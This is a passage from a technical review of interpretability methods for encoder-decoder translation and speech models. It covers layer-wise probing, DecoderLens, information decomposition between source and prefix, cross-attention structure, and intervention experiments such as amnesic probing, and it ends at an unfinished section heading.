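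$$p_i = \frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}}, \qquad A = \sum_{i=1}^{48} p_i A_i, \qquad T_E = A^{\top} E$$

$E$ has one row for each source word, and $T_E$ has one for each target word. In the French example, the row of $T_E$ for "beau" would be a mixture consisting mostly of the encoder's vector for "nice", and $P$ and the output matrix would have to turn that mixture into "beau". A mixture can also handle a target word that corresponds to several source words.

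Xu and colleagues argue that this alignment brings in no target-side information, since no decoder vector enters $T_E$. But the attention weights depend on the decoder's queries, which depend on the target words so far. Through these weights, the decoder has already indicated which source word to translate next. The encoder score measures whether the translation of that word is easy to read from a layer.

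### Word-translation accuracy by layer

These are the accuracies for English-German, in percent. Layer 0 is the word vectors before any layer has processed them. For the last two columns, the researchers bypassed one attention step in the decoder layer under study.

| Layer | Encoder | Decoder | Decoder, no self-attention | Decoder, no cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.73 | 13.72 | | |
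| 1 | 41.85 | 20.52 | 17.46 | 16.47 |
| 2 | 43.75 | 26.06 | 21.03 | 22.91 |
| 3 | 45.49 | 34.13 | 26.68 | 27.79 |
| 4 | 47.14 | 55.00 | 39.43 | 35.32 |
| 5 | 48.35 | 66.14 | 62.60 | 55.84 |
| 6 | 49.22 | 70.80 | 70.13 | 69.03 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that translation already happens in the encoder and even in the input embeddings. The embeddings alone give 40.73%, and six encoder layers add only 8.49 points. Some of this could come from words that are the same in both languages, such as names, because the model used one matrix for its English embeddings, German embeddings and output layer. About 14% of the English tokens also appear in the German translation. But a Czech-English model gave similar results, with 41.87% at the embeddings and 49.39% at layer 6.

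$P$ may do some of the translating itself. A linear map from English word vectors to German ones works like a bilingual dictionary, and the researchers trained $P$ on the full training set. With a randomly initialized encoder and the trained model's alignments, accuracy was 23.66%. Accuracy was 17 points higher with the trained embeddings, so they make translation easier, but $P$ and the alignments can get almost a quarter of the words right without a trained encoder. The random encoder's score was the same at its embeddings and its last layer, which Xu and colleagues take to mean that depth alone adds nothing.

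They also tried translating without the decoder. They passed each encoder vector through $P$ and the output matrix and kept the results in English word order. On a version of BLEU that counts only single words, this scored 33.1 from the embeddings and 48.6 from layer 6, compared with 62.0 for the whole model. On ordinary BLEU, layer 6 scored 13.45 and the whole model 33.26. The encoder's vectors provide many of the right German words, but the decoder is still needed to put them in order and make them fit together.

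In the decoder, layer 4 adds 20.87 points, about as much as the first three layers combined. Xu and colleagues infer that some lower decoder layers do little decoding and call them "lazy". But each of the first three adds between 5.5 and 8.1 points, more than any encoder layer. A lower layer could also help determine which English word to attend to next, improving the prediction at layer 4 without raising its own score much.

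Bypassing either attention step has the largest effect at layer 4. In layers 1 to 3, the two steps matter about equally, but in layers 4 to 6, bypassing cross-attention lowers accuracy more. Each bypass affects only one layer, so the state still contains source information that lower layers added.

### Trading decoder layers for encoder layers

If some decoder layers contribute little, a model might do as well with fewer of them and a deeper encoder. Xu and colleagues trained a series of English-German models to test this and timed them on 3,003 sentences:

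| Encoder layers | Decoder layers | BLEU | Parameters (millions) | Translation time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 27.96 | 62.37 | 44 |
| 8 | 4 | 28.61 | 60.27 | 31 |
| 10 | 2 | 28.47 | 58.17 | 19 |
| 11 | 1 | 27.02 | 57.12 | 13 |
| 18 | 4 | 29.38 | 91.77 | 32 |

The model with ten encoder layers and two decoder layers is 2.3 times as fast as the standard one and scores slightly higher, including on English-French and Czech-English. It is faster because only the decoder has to run again for each new token, so the speed gain doesn't depend on the probe results. The model with 18 encoder layers improves significantly on all three language pairs, but it has 47% more parameters than the standard model, so the gain may come partly from its size.

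These results support the practical advice better than they support the explanation. The researchers trained every model from scratch, so the experiment doesn't test whether the original decoder needed its lower layers. The ten-and-two model's encoder reached 50.35% when probed, only 1.13 points more than the six-layer encoder. Its decoder changed much more, rising from 14.04% to 37.42% and then 68.77% in two layers. By this measure, the extra encoder layers took over little of the word translation, and the remaining decoder layers learned to do more. The two-layer decoder's final accuracy is two points lower than the six-layer decoder's, although the ten-and-two model has the higher BLEU score.

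### Letting the decoder read earlier encoder layers

Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, used the entire decoder to read the encoder and trained nothing. They stop the encoder at layer $i$, apply its final normalization $f$, and let every decoder layer cross-attend to the result:

$$\mathrm{DecoderLens}(x, i) = \mathrm{Dec}\big(f(\mathrm{Enc}(x)_i)\big)$$

The decoder then generates output as usual, so the researcher gets a whole translation, transcript or answer for each encoder layer instead of one word per position.

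In their first test, they asked Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, for the capitals of 193 countries. In all three model sizes, some intermediate encoder layers gave more correct answers than the final layer when the questions were capitalized normally, but the final layer was best when they were in lowercase. Asked about Colombia, one of the models answered correctly from layer 12, produced a remark about friendly Colombians from layer 16, answered "Buenos Aires" from layer 19, and was correct again from layer 24. Layer 24 can't add information about the question, so the vectors from layers 16 and 19 must still have identified the country, even though the decoder couldn't answer correctly from them.

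Langedijk and colleagues conclude that Flan-T5 encodes geographical knowledge better in its intermediate layers. But a correct answer doesn't show that the encoder vectors contain the name of the capital. They may specify only the country and the question, and the decoder may then produce "Bogotá" from its own weights.

The second test used a small model that Langedijk and colleagues trained from scratch to find truth values that satisfy a logical formula. A random well-formed answer is correct about 29% of the time, and answers decoded from the first two of the model's six encoder layers were no better. At layer 3 the model solved simple conjunctions but not formulas with "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two parts is true. For "either not d or not a, but not both", layer 3 made both variables false, as if each "not" applied separately, and layer 4 corrected this. The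 decoder produced variables and truth values in the right order even when the researchers gave it random noise, so well-formed output is not evidence that an encoder layer contains anything relevant.

They next tested the translation model NLLB, which has 12 encoder layers, on 1,012 sentences. Early layers produced fluent text with a few words from the source but little of its meaning. Translation quality rose quickly about halfway through the encoder, except when the target language was Xhosa or Zulu. NLLB normally tells only the decoder which language to write, so the encoder's vectors for an English sentence are the same whether the target is French or Zulu. The slower improvement for Zulu therefore can't mean the middle layers contain less information about the English sentence. Langedijk and colleagues suggest the decoder may handle unfamiliar input badly in these languages.

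### DecoderLens on speech models

For speech, Langedijk and colleagues tested three sizes of Whisper on nine languages. In the 24-layer medium version, a recording about "turning off gadgets that are not in use" produced no text at layers 1 to 7 and "tornado" at layer 9. Layer 15 produced almost the whole sentence, with "news" in place of "in use". The transcript was correct from layer 21. Transcripts generally became usable at earlier layers than translations.

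Glazer and colleagues used the same procedure, under the name Encoder Lens, on 400 recordings with Whisper-large-v3, which has 32 encoder layers. Up to layer 22, the output was mostly empty or punctuation. From layer 20 to 27, the decoder sometimes started correctly and then continued with unrelated but grammatical text. For example, it turned a sentence beginning "Yes, I need repose" into "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." From layer 27 it often repeated itself, and only the last two layers gave fluent, grammatical transcripts.

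The repetition at these layers may reflect how Whisper's decoder handles unfamiliar vectors. Glazer and colleagues ran the same test on Qwen2-Audio, which they describe as a frozen Whisper-large-v3 encoder joined to a language model. Qwen2-Audio transcribed accurately from the last five layers. If the two encoders are identical, then layers 28 to 30 contain enough information for a good transcript, and Whisper's decoder fails to extract it. At earlier layers, Qwen2-Audio output "Kids are talking by the door" for 390 of the 400 recordings, whatever the language. The researchers think this phrase is memorized training data, so we can learn something about the decoder from this output but very little about the recordings.

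In *It's Not a Walk in the Park!*, Zaitova, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) used DecoderLens to find where translation systems lose the meaning of idioms. Two annotators judged 50 outputs per encoder layer for Whisper, NLLB and the speech and text versions of SeamlessM4T. The speech systems produced meaningful translations only from their higher layers. For one Russian idiom, Whisper produced nothing up to layer 20, unrelated text from layer 21, a partly correct translation at layer 31 and a literal one at layer 32. The literal translation is Whisper's actual output, so Whisper does mistranslate the idiom. The empty output from lower layers doesn't help locate the cause of the error, because Whisper also produces empty output at those layers for speech without idioms.

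Earlier layers can also be useful in practice. *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically* reports tests on seven languages that Whisper-large-v2 didn't learn in training. With an upper encoder layer chosen for each language on development data, the character error rate fell for five of the seven. For Javanese, it fell from 41.3% to 36.1% at layer 29, where the output contained fewer Indonesian words. The largest drop was for Kyrgyz, from 138.2% to 100.5%, but the transcript was still useless. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted characters count as errors.

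### Missing information or an unfamiliar format

When DecoderLens gives the decoder the output of an encoder layer it wasn't trained on, that output may hold information in directions that the cross-attention matrices don't pick up. Langedijk and colleagues call this representational drift and list it among the method's limitations. Glazer and colleagues found it crucial to apply the final normalization, which corrects the scale of the vectors but can't undo a rotation.

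Comparing a frozen output layer with a trained probe gives direct evidence of such a mismatch. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied two speech recognizers without cross-attention. One, a CTC model, uses a single linear layer to label each short frame of sound. When they passed the outputs of earlier encoder layers to this output layer, the word error rate was between 108% and 515%, even for the layer just below the last. Linear probes on the same encoder predicted the written character for each frame with 81% accuracy two layers before the end and 92% one layer before. The output layer and the probes are both linear, so the frozen output layer failed on vectors from which a retrained one could recover most of the labels. The labels were the recognizer's own final choices, which probably include many frames with no character, so 81% may overstate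 how much of the text was available.

Sayed and colleagues also checked whether their procedure reproduced the normal output at the final layer. It did for the CTC model, to two decimal places, but for the other model the word error rate was 2.3 to 12.5 points higher than normal, purely because of how they inserted the vectors. Researchers using DecoderLens need to run the same check before they interpret differences between layers.

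Training can remove the mismatch. *Multi-Layer Softmaxing during Training Neural Machine Translation for Flexible Decoding* (2019) describes a translation model that was trained on the outputs of all its layers and could then run with fewer encoder and decoder layers without appreciable loss of quality. A follow-up, *Balancing Cost and Benefit with Tied-Multi Transformers* (2020), compared one such model with 36 separately trained models, one for each combination of one to six encoder layers and one to six decoder layers. But this training also changes the encoder, so a good translation from encoder layer 3 doesn't show that layer 3 of an ordinary model contains the same information.

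A researcher could study an ordinary model by keeping it frozen and training a linear map from layer $i$ to the format of the final encoder layer, an option Langedijk and colleagues mention but didn't try. If the map restored the correct output, the original failure would have been at least partly due to format. But the map could also learn part of the task, as $P$ may have done in Xu and colleagues' experiment, so it would need controls like those for any other probe.

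*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested decoder-only models on 72 combinations of model and task. The logit lens recovered the answer in 61, a tuned lens in one more, and a non-linear probe in another five. On a task about the colours of objects, the probe ranked the right answer in its top ten 82% to 88% of the time. It did at least as well on a control task, so without that control the researchers would have wrongly counted the colours as decodable.

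*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) introduces V-Lens, another method, for models that take images as input. V-Lens back-propagates through the whole decoder to measure how small changes in an encoder state affect the decoder's final layer, then averages the resulting matrix, the Jacobian, over image patches. The method avoids making the decoder process an intermediate encoder layer as if it were the final one. However, the Jacobian is only a linear approximation, and averaging can hide effects that depend on the particular image or on the text so far.

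## Why encoder and decoder results cannot be read separately

Most of the studies so far report one score for the encoder and one for the decoder, and readers compare the two. This comparison is hard to interpret because the decoder builds its states from both the encoder's output and the prefix, so its score reflects both sources. Removing one source may also have no visible effect, because the other can supply the same information.

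### How much a decoder state can contain

Let $H$ be the encoder's output for a whole sentence, $P$ the prefix, and $D$ a decoder state at one layer and position. The frozen model computes $D$ from $H$ and $P$ and nothing else. As with encoder layers, computation can't add information about a property $Z$ (the data-processing inequality), so

$$I(Z;D) \;\le\; I(Z;H,P)$$

The chain rule for mutual information splits the right-hand side into what $H$ provides and what $P$ adds for someone who already has $H$:

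$$I(Z;D) \;\le\; I(Z;H) + I(Z;P\mid H)$$

Suppose $Z$ is the choice between two French past tenses, and the English source doesn't determine which to use. If the prefix already shows which one the human translator picked, the second term is positive, and a decoder probe can score higher than any encoder probe by reading the prefix. The Whisper probes for "livre" and "livres" had this advantage because the spelling showed the answer. A low encoder score may also mean only that the model combines the clues later. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) summarizes earlier work as finding that encoder-decoder models seem to integrate context in the decoder.

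A decoder probe can also score much lower than an encoder probe, because the inequality sets only an upper limit. $H$ has one vector for every source word, while $D$ is a single vector. At the decoder's final layer, its only job is to predict the next word, so a property that doesn't affect that word has no reason to stay easy to extract. (States at lower layers also serve later positions, through self-attention.)

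The exact mutual information hardly shrinks, as Pimentel and colleagues argued for encoders. The inequality also doesn't have to hold for a linear probe, which may do better on $D$ than on $H$ and $P$ combined if the decoder has made the property easier to extract.

In *Analyzing Gender Translation Errors to Identify Information Flows*, Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes to predict a person's gender from single vectors in a six-layer Transformer that translates French sentences such as "l'actrice a terminé son travail" ("the actress has finished her work") into English. The decoder state for "The", the first English word, gave 92.0% accuracy at layer 2. "The" is the same for men and women, so the English prefix gives no information about gender, and that information must have reached the decoder through cross-attention.

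The best encoder vector reached only 91.0%, but the encoder probes received one word's vector at a time and never those of the subject, whereas cross-attention gave the decoder access to all of $H$. The lower accuracy therefore doesn't show that the encoder had less information. Decoder accuracy at "The" then fell to 87.7% by layer 6. This may be because the upper layers mainly represent the next word, and the English noun after "The" shows no gender in 94.5% of the test sentences.

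### Information that separate probes count twice or miss

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divide the information that two sources provide into four parts. Applied to $H$ and $P$, these are the unique information in each ($U_H$ and $U_P$), the redundant information that both provide ($R$), and the synergistic information that only the combination provides ($S$):

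$$I(Z;H,P) = U_H + U_P + R + S$$

$$I(Z;H) = U_H + R, \qquad I(Z;P) = U_P + R$$

An ideal probe on $H$ and another on $P$ would both count $R$, and neither would count $S$. The term $I(Z;P\mid H)$ in the upper limit equals $U_P + S$, so a decoder state can contain synergistic information that appears in neither separate score. Subtracting the separate scores from the joint one gives

$$I(Z;H,P) - I(Z;H) - I(Z;P) = S - R$$

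Co-information, an older measure, is the same difference with the opposite sign, as *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) explains. It can be zero because the sources neither overlap nor combine, or because redundancy and synergy cancel. In one of Williams and Beer's examples, each source provides 0.918 bits about a property with three equally likely values, and together they provide 1.585 bits. Their decomposition gives 0.585 bits of redundancy and 0.333 bits of synergy, but the difference, −0.252 bits, suggests only overlap.

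These numbers depend on how one defines redundancy, because the three measurable quantities don't determine four unknowns. Williams and Beer define it by taking, for each value of $Z$, the smaller of the two amounts of information that the sources provide about that value, then averaging over the values. Other definitions exist. In the approach that *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) describes, each source's relation to the property is enough to determine the unique information, but not whether there is any synergy.

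An invented example shows why. A researcher wants to know whether a decoder state reveals a mismatch in number between the source and the translation so far. She pairs English sentences with French prefixes so that all four combinations are equally common:

| Subject in the source | Subject in the prefix | Mismatch ($Z$) |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | No |
| Singular | Plural | Yes |
| Plural | Singular | Yes |
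| Plural | Plural | No |

$Z$ is the exclusive-or of a source bit and a prefix bit, so it is 1 when they mismatch. Half of the singular sources and half of the plural ones have a mismatch, so even the best possible probe on $H$ alone is right only 50% of the time. The same is true for $P$, but a probe that receives both can be right 100% of the time. In bits, $I(Z;H)$ and $I(Z;P)$ are both 0, while $I(Z;P\mid H)$ is 1. If the labels had been random, the separate probes would also have scored 50%, but no joint probe could have done better.

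Now suppose a linear probe on $D$ scores 100%. Its score would fall to 50% with the source removed, so the decoder depends on the source. A researcher who only compared the 100% with the encoder's 50% might miss this and conclude that the encoder contributes nothing. Conditional probing would avoid that mistake, but its result would depend on the probe. A linear baseline can't compute the exclusive-or from the two bits, so the whole bit would count as the decoder's contribution. None of it would if the baseline had a hidden layer, which would let it compute the exclusive-or.

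### When either source is enough

In the next invented example, the source sentence and the French prefix carry the same gender cue. A model translating "The actress is happy" has written "L'actrice est", and the next word should be "heureuse", the feminine form of "happy". The researcher can remove the cue from the source sentence by changing "actress" to "artist", and from the prefix by changing "L'actrice" to "L'artiste", which is the same for both genders.

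| Source | Prefix | Probability of "heureuse" |
|---|---|---|
| The actress is happy | L'actrice est | 0.95 |
| The artist is happy | L'actrice est | 0.93 |
| The actress is happy | L'artiste est | 0.92 |
| The artist is happy | L'artiste est | 0.10 |

Let $Y_{sp}$ be the probability when the source cue is present ($s=1$) or absent ($s=0$), and likewise for the prefix cue $p$. Removing the source cue lowers the probability by $Y_{11}-Y_{01}=0.02$, and removing the prefix cue lowers it by $Y_{11}-Y_{10}=0.03$. These effects sum to 0.05, but removing both cues lowers it by $Y_{11}-Y_{00}=0.85$. The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't account for:

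$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Interaction} &= (Y_{11}-Y_{00}) - (Y_{11}-Y_{01}) - (Y_{11}-Y_{10})\\
&= Y_{01}+Y_{10}-Y_{11}-Y_{00}\\
&= 0.80
\end{aligned}$$

Probes would find gender in both $H$ and $D$, but removing either cue would barely change the output. A researcher who tested one cue at a time might conclude that the model uses neither. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls this problem overdetermination. If either of two causes is enough to produce an effect, removing one at a time will not reveal either.

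Adding cues gives the opposite impression. With neither cue, the probability is 0.10. Adding only the source cue raises it to 0.92, and adding only the prefix cue raises it to 0.93. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares redundant components to an OR gate, where restoring either one has an effect but removing either one doesn't. For an AND gate, which needs both inputs, the reverse is true. If "heureuse" had a probability of 0.95 with both cues and 0.10 in the other three cases, removing either cue or both would lower the probability by 0.85, and the interaction would be −0.85.

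The sign of the interaction differs between papers, and even within one paper. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studies patching, which copies internal states between runs. Its formula for the interaction among several components patched together gives +0.80 for the actress example, while its formula for the interaction between one component and the rest of the model gives −0.80. With the second sign, the effect of removing a component equals the effect of restoring it plus the interaction, here $0.82-0.80=0.02$.

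The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. In the actress example, the separate effects sum to 0.86 in log-odds and the joint effect is 5.14, so the interaction is 83% of the joint effect, compared with 94% for probabilities. The cues are largely redundant on both scales. In other cases the two scales can give different results, because cues whose effects add up in log-odds can appear to interact in probabilities, which can't rise above 1.

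Redundancy like this occurs in real models, though the clearest measurements come from GPT-2 small, a decoder-only model. Given a sentence about Mary and John that ends "John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and three attention heads contribute much of that prediction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing these three heads changes the model's preference for the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

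In encoder-decoder models, redundancy could explain why a probe sometimes finds information in an encoder vector even though replacing that vector barely changes the output. *Screening Gender Transfer in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) describes three routes by which gender could get from "l'actrice" to "her". The decoder could attend to the French noun, use the English noun in the prefix, or attend to "son", whose encoder vector has picked up the gender from the noun. A probe predicted gender from the "son" vector with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing that vector with an average over both genders only changed the share of translations with "her" from 13.4% to 13.2%.

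The paper infers that little information passes through the vector for "son". The result could also mean that the other routes supplied the same cue, in which case changing that one vector would have little effect even if the model normally uses it. The model also rarely chose "her" to begin with, so the share of "her" had little room to fall.

### Which encoder directions reach the decoder

An encoder probe can use any direction in the vector space, but does the decoder have access to all of them? In the standard design, it reads the final encoder layer only through the key and value matrices of cross-attention. Take a model with vectors of 512 numbers and eight heads of 64. Changing an encoder vector $h_i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in a direction $u$ changes head $m$'s value vector and attention score by

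$$\Delta v_i^{(m)} = \varepsilon\, u W_m^V, \qquad \Delta\,\text{score}_{t,i}^{(m)} = \varepsilon\,\frac{q_t^{(m)} \cdot (u W_m^K)}{\sqrt{64}}$$

The value change affects what the head passes on, and the score change affects where it attends. A single head's value matrix has 64 columns, so at least $512-64=448$ independent directions have no effect on its values. At least 384 affect neither its values nor its keys.

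Placed side by side, however, the value matrices of all eight heads form one square matrix with $8 \times 64 = 512$ columns. *Quantifying Cross-Attention Interaction in Transformers for Interpreting TCR-pMHC Binding* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025) writes the key and value projections as square matrices for the same reason. A square matrix maps a nonzero direction to exactly zero only if its determinant is exactly zero, which is very unlikely after ordinary training. The same applies to the output matrix that combines the heads. Each decoder layer also has its own matrices, so a direction is lost completely only if every layer maps it to zero.

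This argument requires at least as many value columns as encoder dimensions. Some designs have fewer because they share keys and values between heads to save memory. With two shared sets of 64 value columns and a 512-dimensional encoder, the values in a single layer would omit at least 384 directions of the encoder output, although other layers might include them.

In the standard design, almost any property decodable from the encoder's final layer can affect the decoder, but the strength of the effect varies greatly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the combined value matrix stretches one direction by a factor of 2 and shrinks another to 0.02 times its length. Equal differences along the two directions then differ a hundredfold in size when they reach the decoder. An encoder probe may reach the same accuracy for both, because it can make up for a small signal with larger weights. The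 decoder's matrices are fixed, and it has to use the signal alongside everything else in its state.

The strength also depends on attention at the current step. The contribution of position $i$ to the decoder at step $t$ is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{8} \alpha_{t,i}^{(m)}\, h_i\, W_m^V W_m^O$$

where $W_m^O$ is the part of the output matrix that belongs to head $m$. If one head gives "nice" a weight of 0.9 and the other seven give it 0.01 each, the decoder receives mostly the 64 numbers that the one head extracts from that vector. What the other heads extract has only a ninetieth of the weight, and may become important when their attention shifts at a later step.

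The formula also shows why interactions are likely. The decoder's query depends on the prefix and helps set the weights $\alpha$, which multiply values from the source. The effect of a source vector therefore depends on the prefix even before the feed-forward network and the softmax add non-linearity. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if the effects of the two changes are additive, which they generally aren't in cross-attention.

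### The same encoder output at different steps

The encoder runs once per sentence, so $H$ stays the same while the prefix grows. An encoder probe therefore gives one result, whereas a decoder probe or an intervention can give a different result at every step. In the actress example, removing the source cue causes a drop of 0.02 once the prefix contains "L'actrice", but a drop of $0.92-0.10=0.82$ when the prefix is gender-neutral. Averaging over all positions would hide the few where the model depends on the source.

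Measurements of real translation models also vary by step. In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (2021), the model predicts "gentlemen" largely from the prefix, where "ladies" is the most important word. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports that the source's contribution spreads over more words until about two thirds of the translation is complete, then concentrates again. It is also widely spread at the final punctuation mark and the end marker.

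Where the prefix comes from matters too. Under teacher forcing, a human translator wrote it, so it can contain information about $Z$ that $H$ lacks. When the model always takes its own most likely token, $H$ determines the whole prefix. Then $I(Z;P\mid H)=0$, and the upper limit becomes

$$I(Z;D) \;\le\; I(Z;H)$$

Random sampling doesn't change this if the researcher fixed $Z$ in advance, for example as the tense in a reference translation, because the random draws are independent of $Z$. Sampling does change it if $Z$ is a property of the text the model generates. Under teacher forcing, a decoder probe's advantage over an encoder probe may therefore come partly from the human translation.

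Interventions also give different results with a forced prefix than with free generation. Changing "actress" to "artist" while forcing the prefix "L'actrice est" lowers the probability of "heureuse" by 0.02. If the model retranslates from the start and writes "L'artiste est", the same change lowers it by 0.85. The 0.02 is the effect of the source with the prefix held fixed, while the 0.85 also includes the effect of the source on the prefix. Both procedures are valid, but a study of how the finished system behaves needs free generation.

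Teacher forcing may also change how much the decoder relies on the source. The 2020 study of source and target contributions found that translation models used the source more, and with more focused contributions, when continuing their own prefixes than when continuing reference translations.

### What an experiment has to vary

To measure an interaction, a researcher has to vary the source cue and the prefix cue independently and record all four combinations at the same decoding step. Ordinary translation data has almost no examples with only one cue, because "the actress" usually comes with "L'actrice" and "the artist" with "L'artiste". The researcher has to create these examples by forcing prefixes that don't match the source. Using neutral words like "artiste" makes the mismatched pairs less strange than outright contradictions.

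A separately trained language model can only partly substitute for the prefix-only case. Wisniewski and colleagues trained one on English text and compared it with their translation model on "The [noun] has finished", followed by "his" or "her". Without access to the French, the language model strongly preferred "his". The translation model gave both pronouns higher probabilities, but the increase was usually larger for "his". This shows that the source affects the choice, but not how much the translation model's own decoder takes from the prefix, since the two models have different weights. Wisniewski and colleagues mention a closer substitute, running the translation model itself with every source word masked.

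The result also depends on what replaces a removed cue. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by the effect of removing each one and, separately, of restoring it. The two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.996) when the inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. With three new names in the Mary and John task, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. They prove that the interaction is small when the replacement barely changes the internal states. Finding no interaction with a one-word swap is therefore weak evidence that the sources work independently.

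Each added cue doubles the number of combinations to test. Gong and colleagues avoid testing them all by measuring each component's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of components. The difference between the two effects equals the sum of all the component's interactions with that set. In a translation model, one could remove encoder vectors one at a time, first with the prefix cue present and then without it. For 20 encoder vectors, this would take 42 runs, including two with every vector in place, while testing every subset would take more than a million. The method would identify vectors that become important when the prefix cue is removed, but it wouldn't find two encoder vectors that can substitute for each other.

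Measuring each link between the encoder and the output separately doesn't establish that the encoder affects the output. A change to the encoder may alter a decoder state, and a change to that state may alter the output, without the encoder change affecting the output. In Mueller's example, a hiker sees a falling boulder and ducks, which saves the hiker's life. The boulder causes the ducking, but it doesn't save the hiker. He notes that dependence is more likely to carry through when everything has to pass through the middle link. All source information passes through the complete encoder output $H$, but information can usually bypass a single encoder vector or a mid-layer decoder state. An experiment on one of those states therefore has to measure the final output as well as the next state.

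## Experiments that change encoder or decoder states

Probes can't show whether a model uses what they find, but interventions can test it. An intervention changes a state partway through a run and lets the rest of the model continue from the changed version. If $h$ is the original state and $\tilde{h}$ the changed one, the effect on the probability of an output token $y$ is

$$\text{Effect} = p(y \mid h) - p(y \mid \tilde{h})$$

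*PatchLens* (2026) distinguishes reading internal states, which shows what a model represents, from modifying them, which shows what it uses. A modification shows this only if it affects the intended property and little else, which is hard to achieve.

Suppose a model translates "The actress is happy" into French, and a probe can find the gender in the encoder's vector for "actress". A researcher can remove the gender so that a new probe no longer finds it, edit the vector until the probe classifies it as masculine, or replace it with the vector for "actor" from a run on "The actor is happy", which is called activation patching. After removal, she can predict only that the model will do worse at choosing between "heureux" and "heureuse", whereas after an edit or a swap, she can predict that it should choose "heureux".

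### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested removal on BERT, an encoder-only model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, then deleted from every vector the directions that the probe relied on. For a single direction $w$, the calculation is

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

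A new probe may still predict the property from other directions, so they trained another, deleted its directions too, and continued until a probe scored within one point of the majority baseline. Each round removes as many directions as there are labels. For coarse parts of speech, which have 12 labels, this took 22 rounds and removed 264 of the 768 directions in BERT's vectors.

One study removed each property from BERT's final layer and measured how often the model's output layer still predicted the correct word at each position. As a control, it removed the same number of random directions. Accuracy before any removal was 94%.

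| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Majority baseline (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
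| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes find phrase boundaries about 25 points more accurately than the baseline, but removing information about these boundaries from BERT's states makes it very slightly better at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a high probe score doesn't mean the model later uses the property. They also report almost no correlation (0.085) between probe accuracy and the effect of removing a property, but six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

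The random control weakens the claim that grammatical relations are important for word prediction. Deleting 738 random directions already lowers performance by 82 points, and deleting the probe's directions instead lowers it by only 5 more. The evidence for coarse parts of speech is much better, because deleting the probe's directions lowers performance by 32 points, compared with 4 for random directions.

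BERT scored 94% in this experiment because the word it had to name was part of its input. When the researchers masked the word, accuracy was about 57% before they removed any information. Removing information about coarse parts of speech lowered it to 33.3%. Removing information about where phrases end lowered it by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions, so phrase boundaries seem to help BERT a little when it predicts a masked word. Decoder experiments also need to distinguish the newest word in the prefix, which is part of the input, from the next word, which is not.

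### Editing states with a probe's gradients

Two years earlier, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, had reached a more favourable conclusion about probes. They studied subject-verb agreement in a language model with two LSTM layers. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", for example, the model must keep track of the singular subject "estimate" until it reaches the verb. On sentences with at least three words between subject and verb, the model gave the correct verb form the higher probability 78.1% of the time, or 70.7% when the researchers replaced the words with random ones of the same grammatical type.

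They trained probes to predict from the model's states whether the verb should be singular or plural. For the second layer's memory cell, average accuracy was 91% on sentences where the model chose the right verb and 65% where it chose the wrong one. The gap was already there at the subject, before any other noun could cause confusion, so they intervened at that point. A gradient edit has the general form

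$$\tilde{h} = h - \eta\, \nabla_h\, \mathcal{L}\big(g(h), z\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error of the probe $g$ when the desired label is $z$, and $\eta$ is the size of the step. The probe's weights stay fixed, and the state moves in the direction that makes the probe more confident of $z$. The model then processes the remaining words from the edited state.

Giulianelli and colleagues report that their edit greatly increased agreement accuracy, but according to Belinkov's review, it had only a small effect on language modelling in general. The review contrasts their conclusion that probes can identify features the model uses with Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that probes don't always do so. The two conclusions are compatible, because a probe may find a feature the model uses in one case and an unused feature in another. The practical disagreement is about how much to infer from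 a high probe score.

The results differ partly because the studies tested different properties in different ways. Number directly determines the form of an English present-tense verb, and Giulianelli and colleagues measured accuracy on those verbs, while Elazar and colleagues averaged over all words. The agreement edit changed general performance so little that it might also have looked unimportant under that average. Similarly, phrase boundaries could matter for a few words without visibly affecting the average.

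The two groups also intervened at different points. The LSTM still had several words to process after the edit, while BERT had only its output layer left. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may already have used the phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

Strengthening a feature and removing it test different things. If a model responds when a researcher strengthens a weak cue, the model can use that cue, but it may do just as well without it because it has another source for the same information. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) also distinguishes between removing information and changing it, and describes gradient edits as powerful but less controllable.

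### Tracking beakers and rooms in BART and T5

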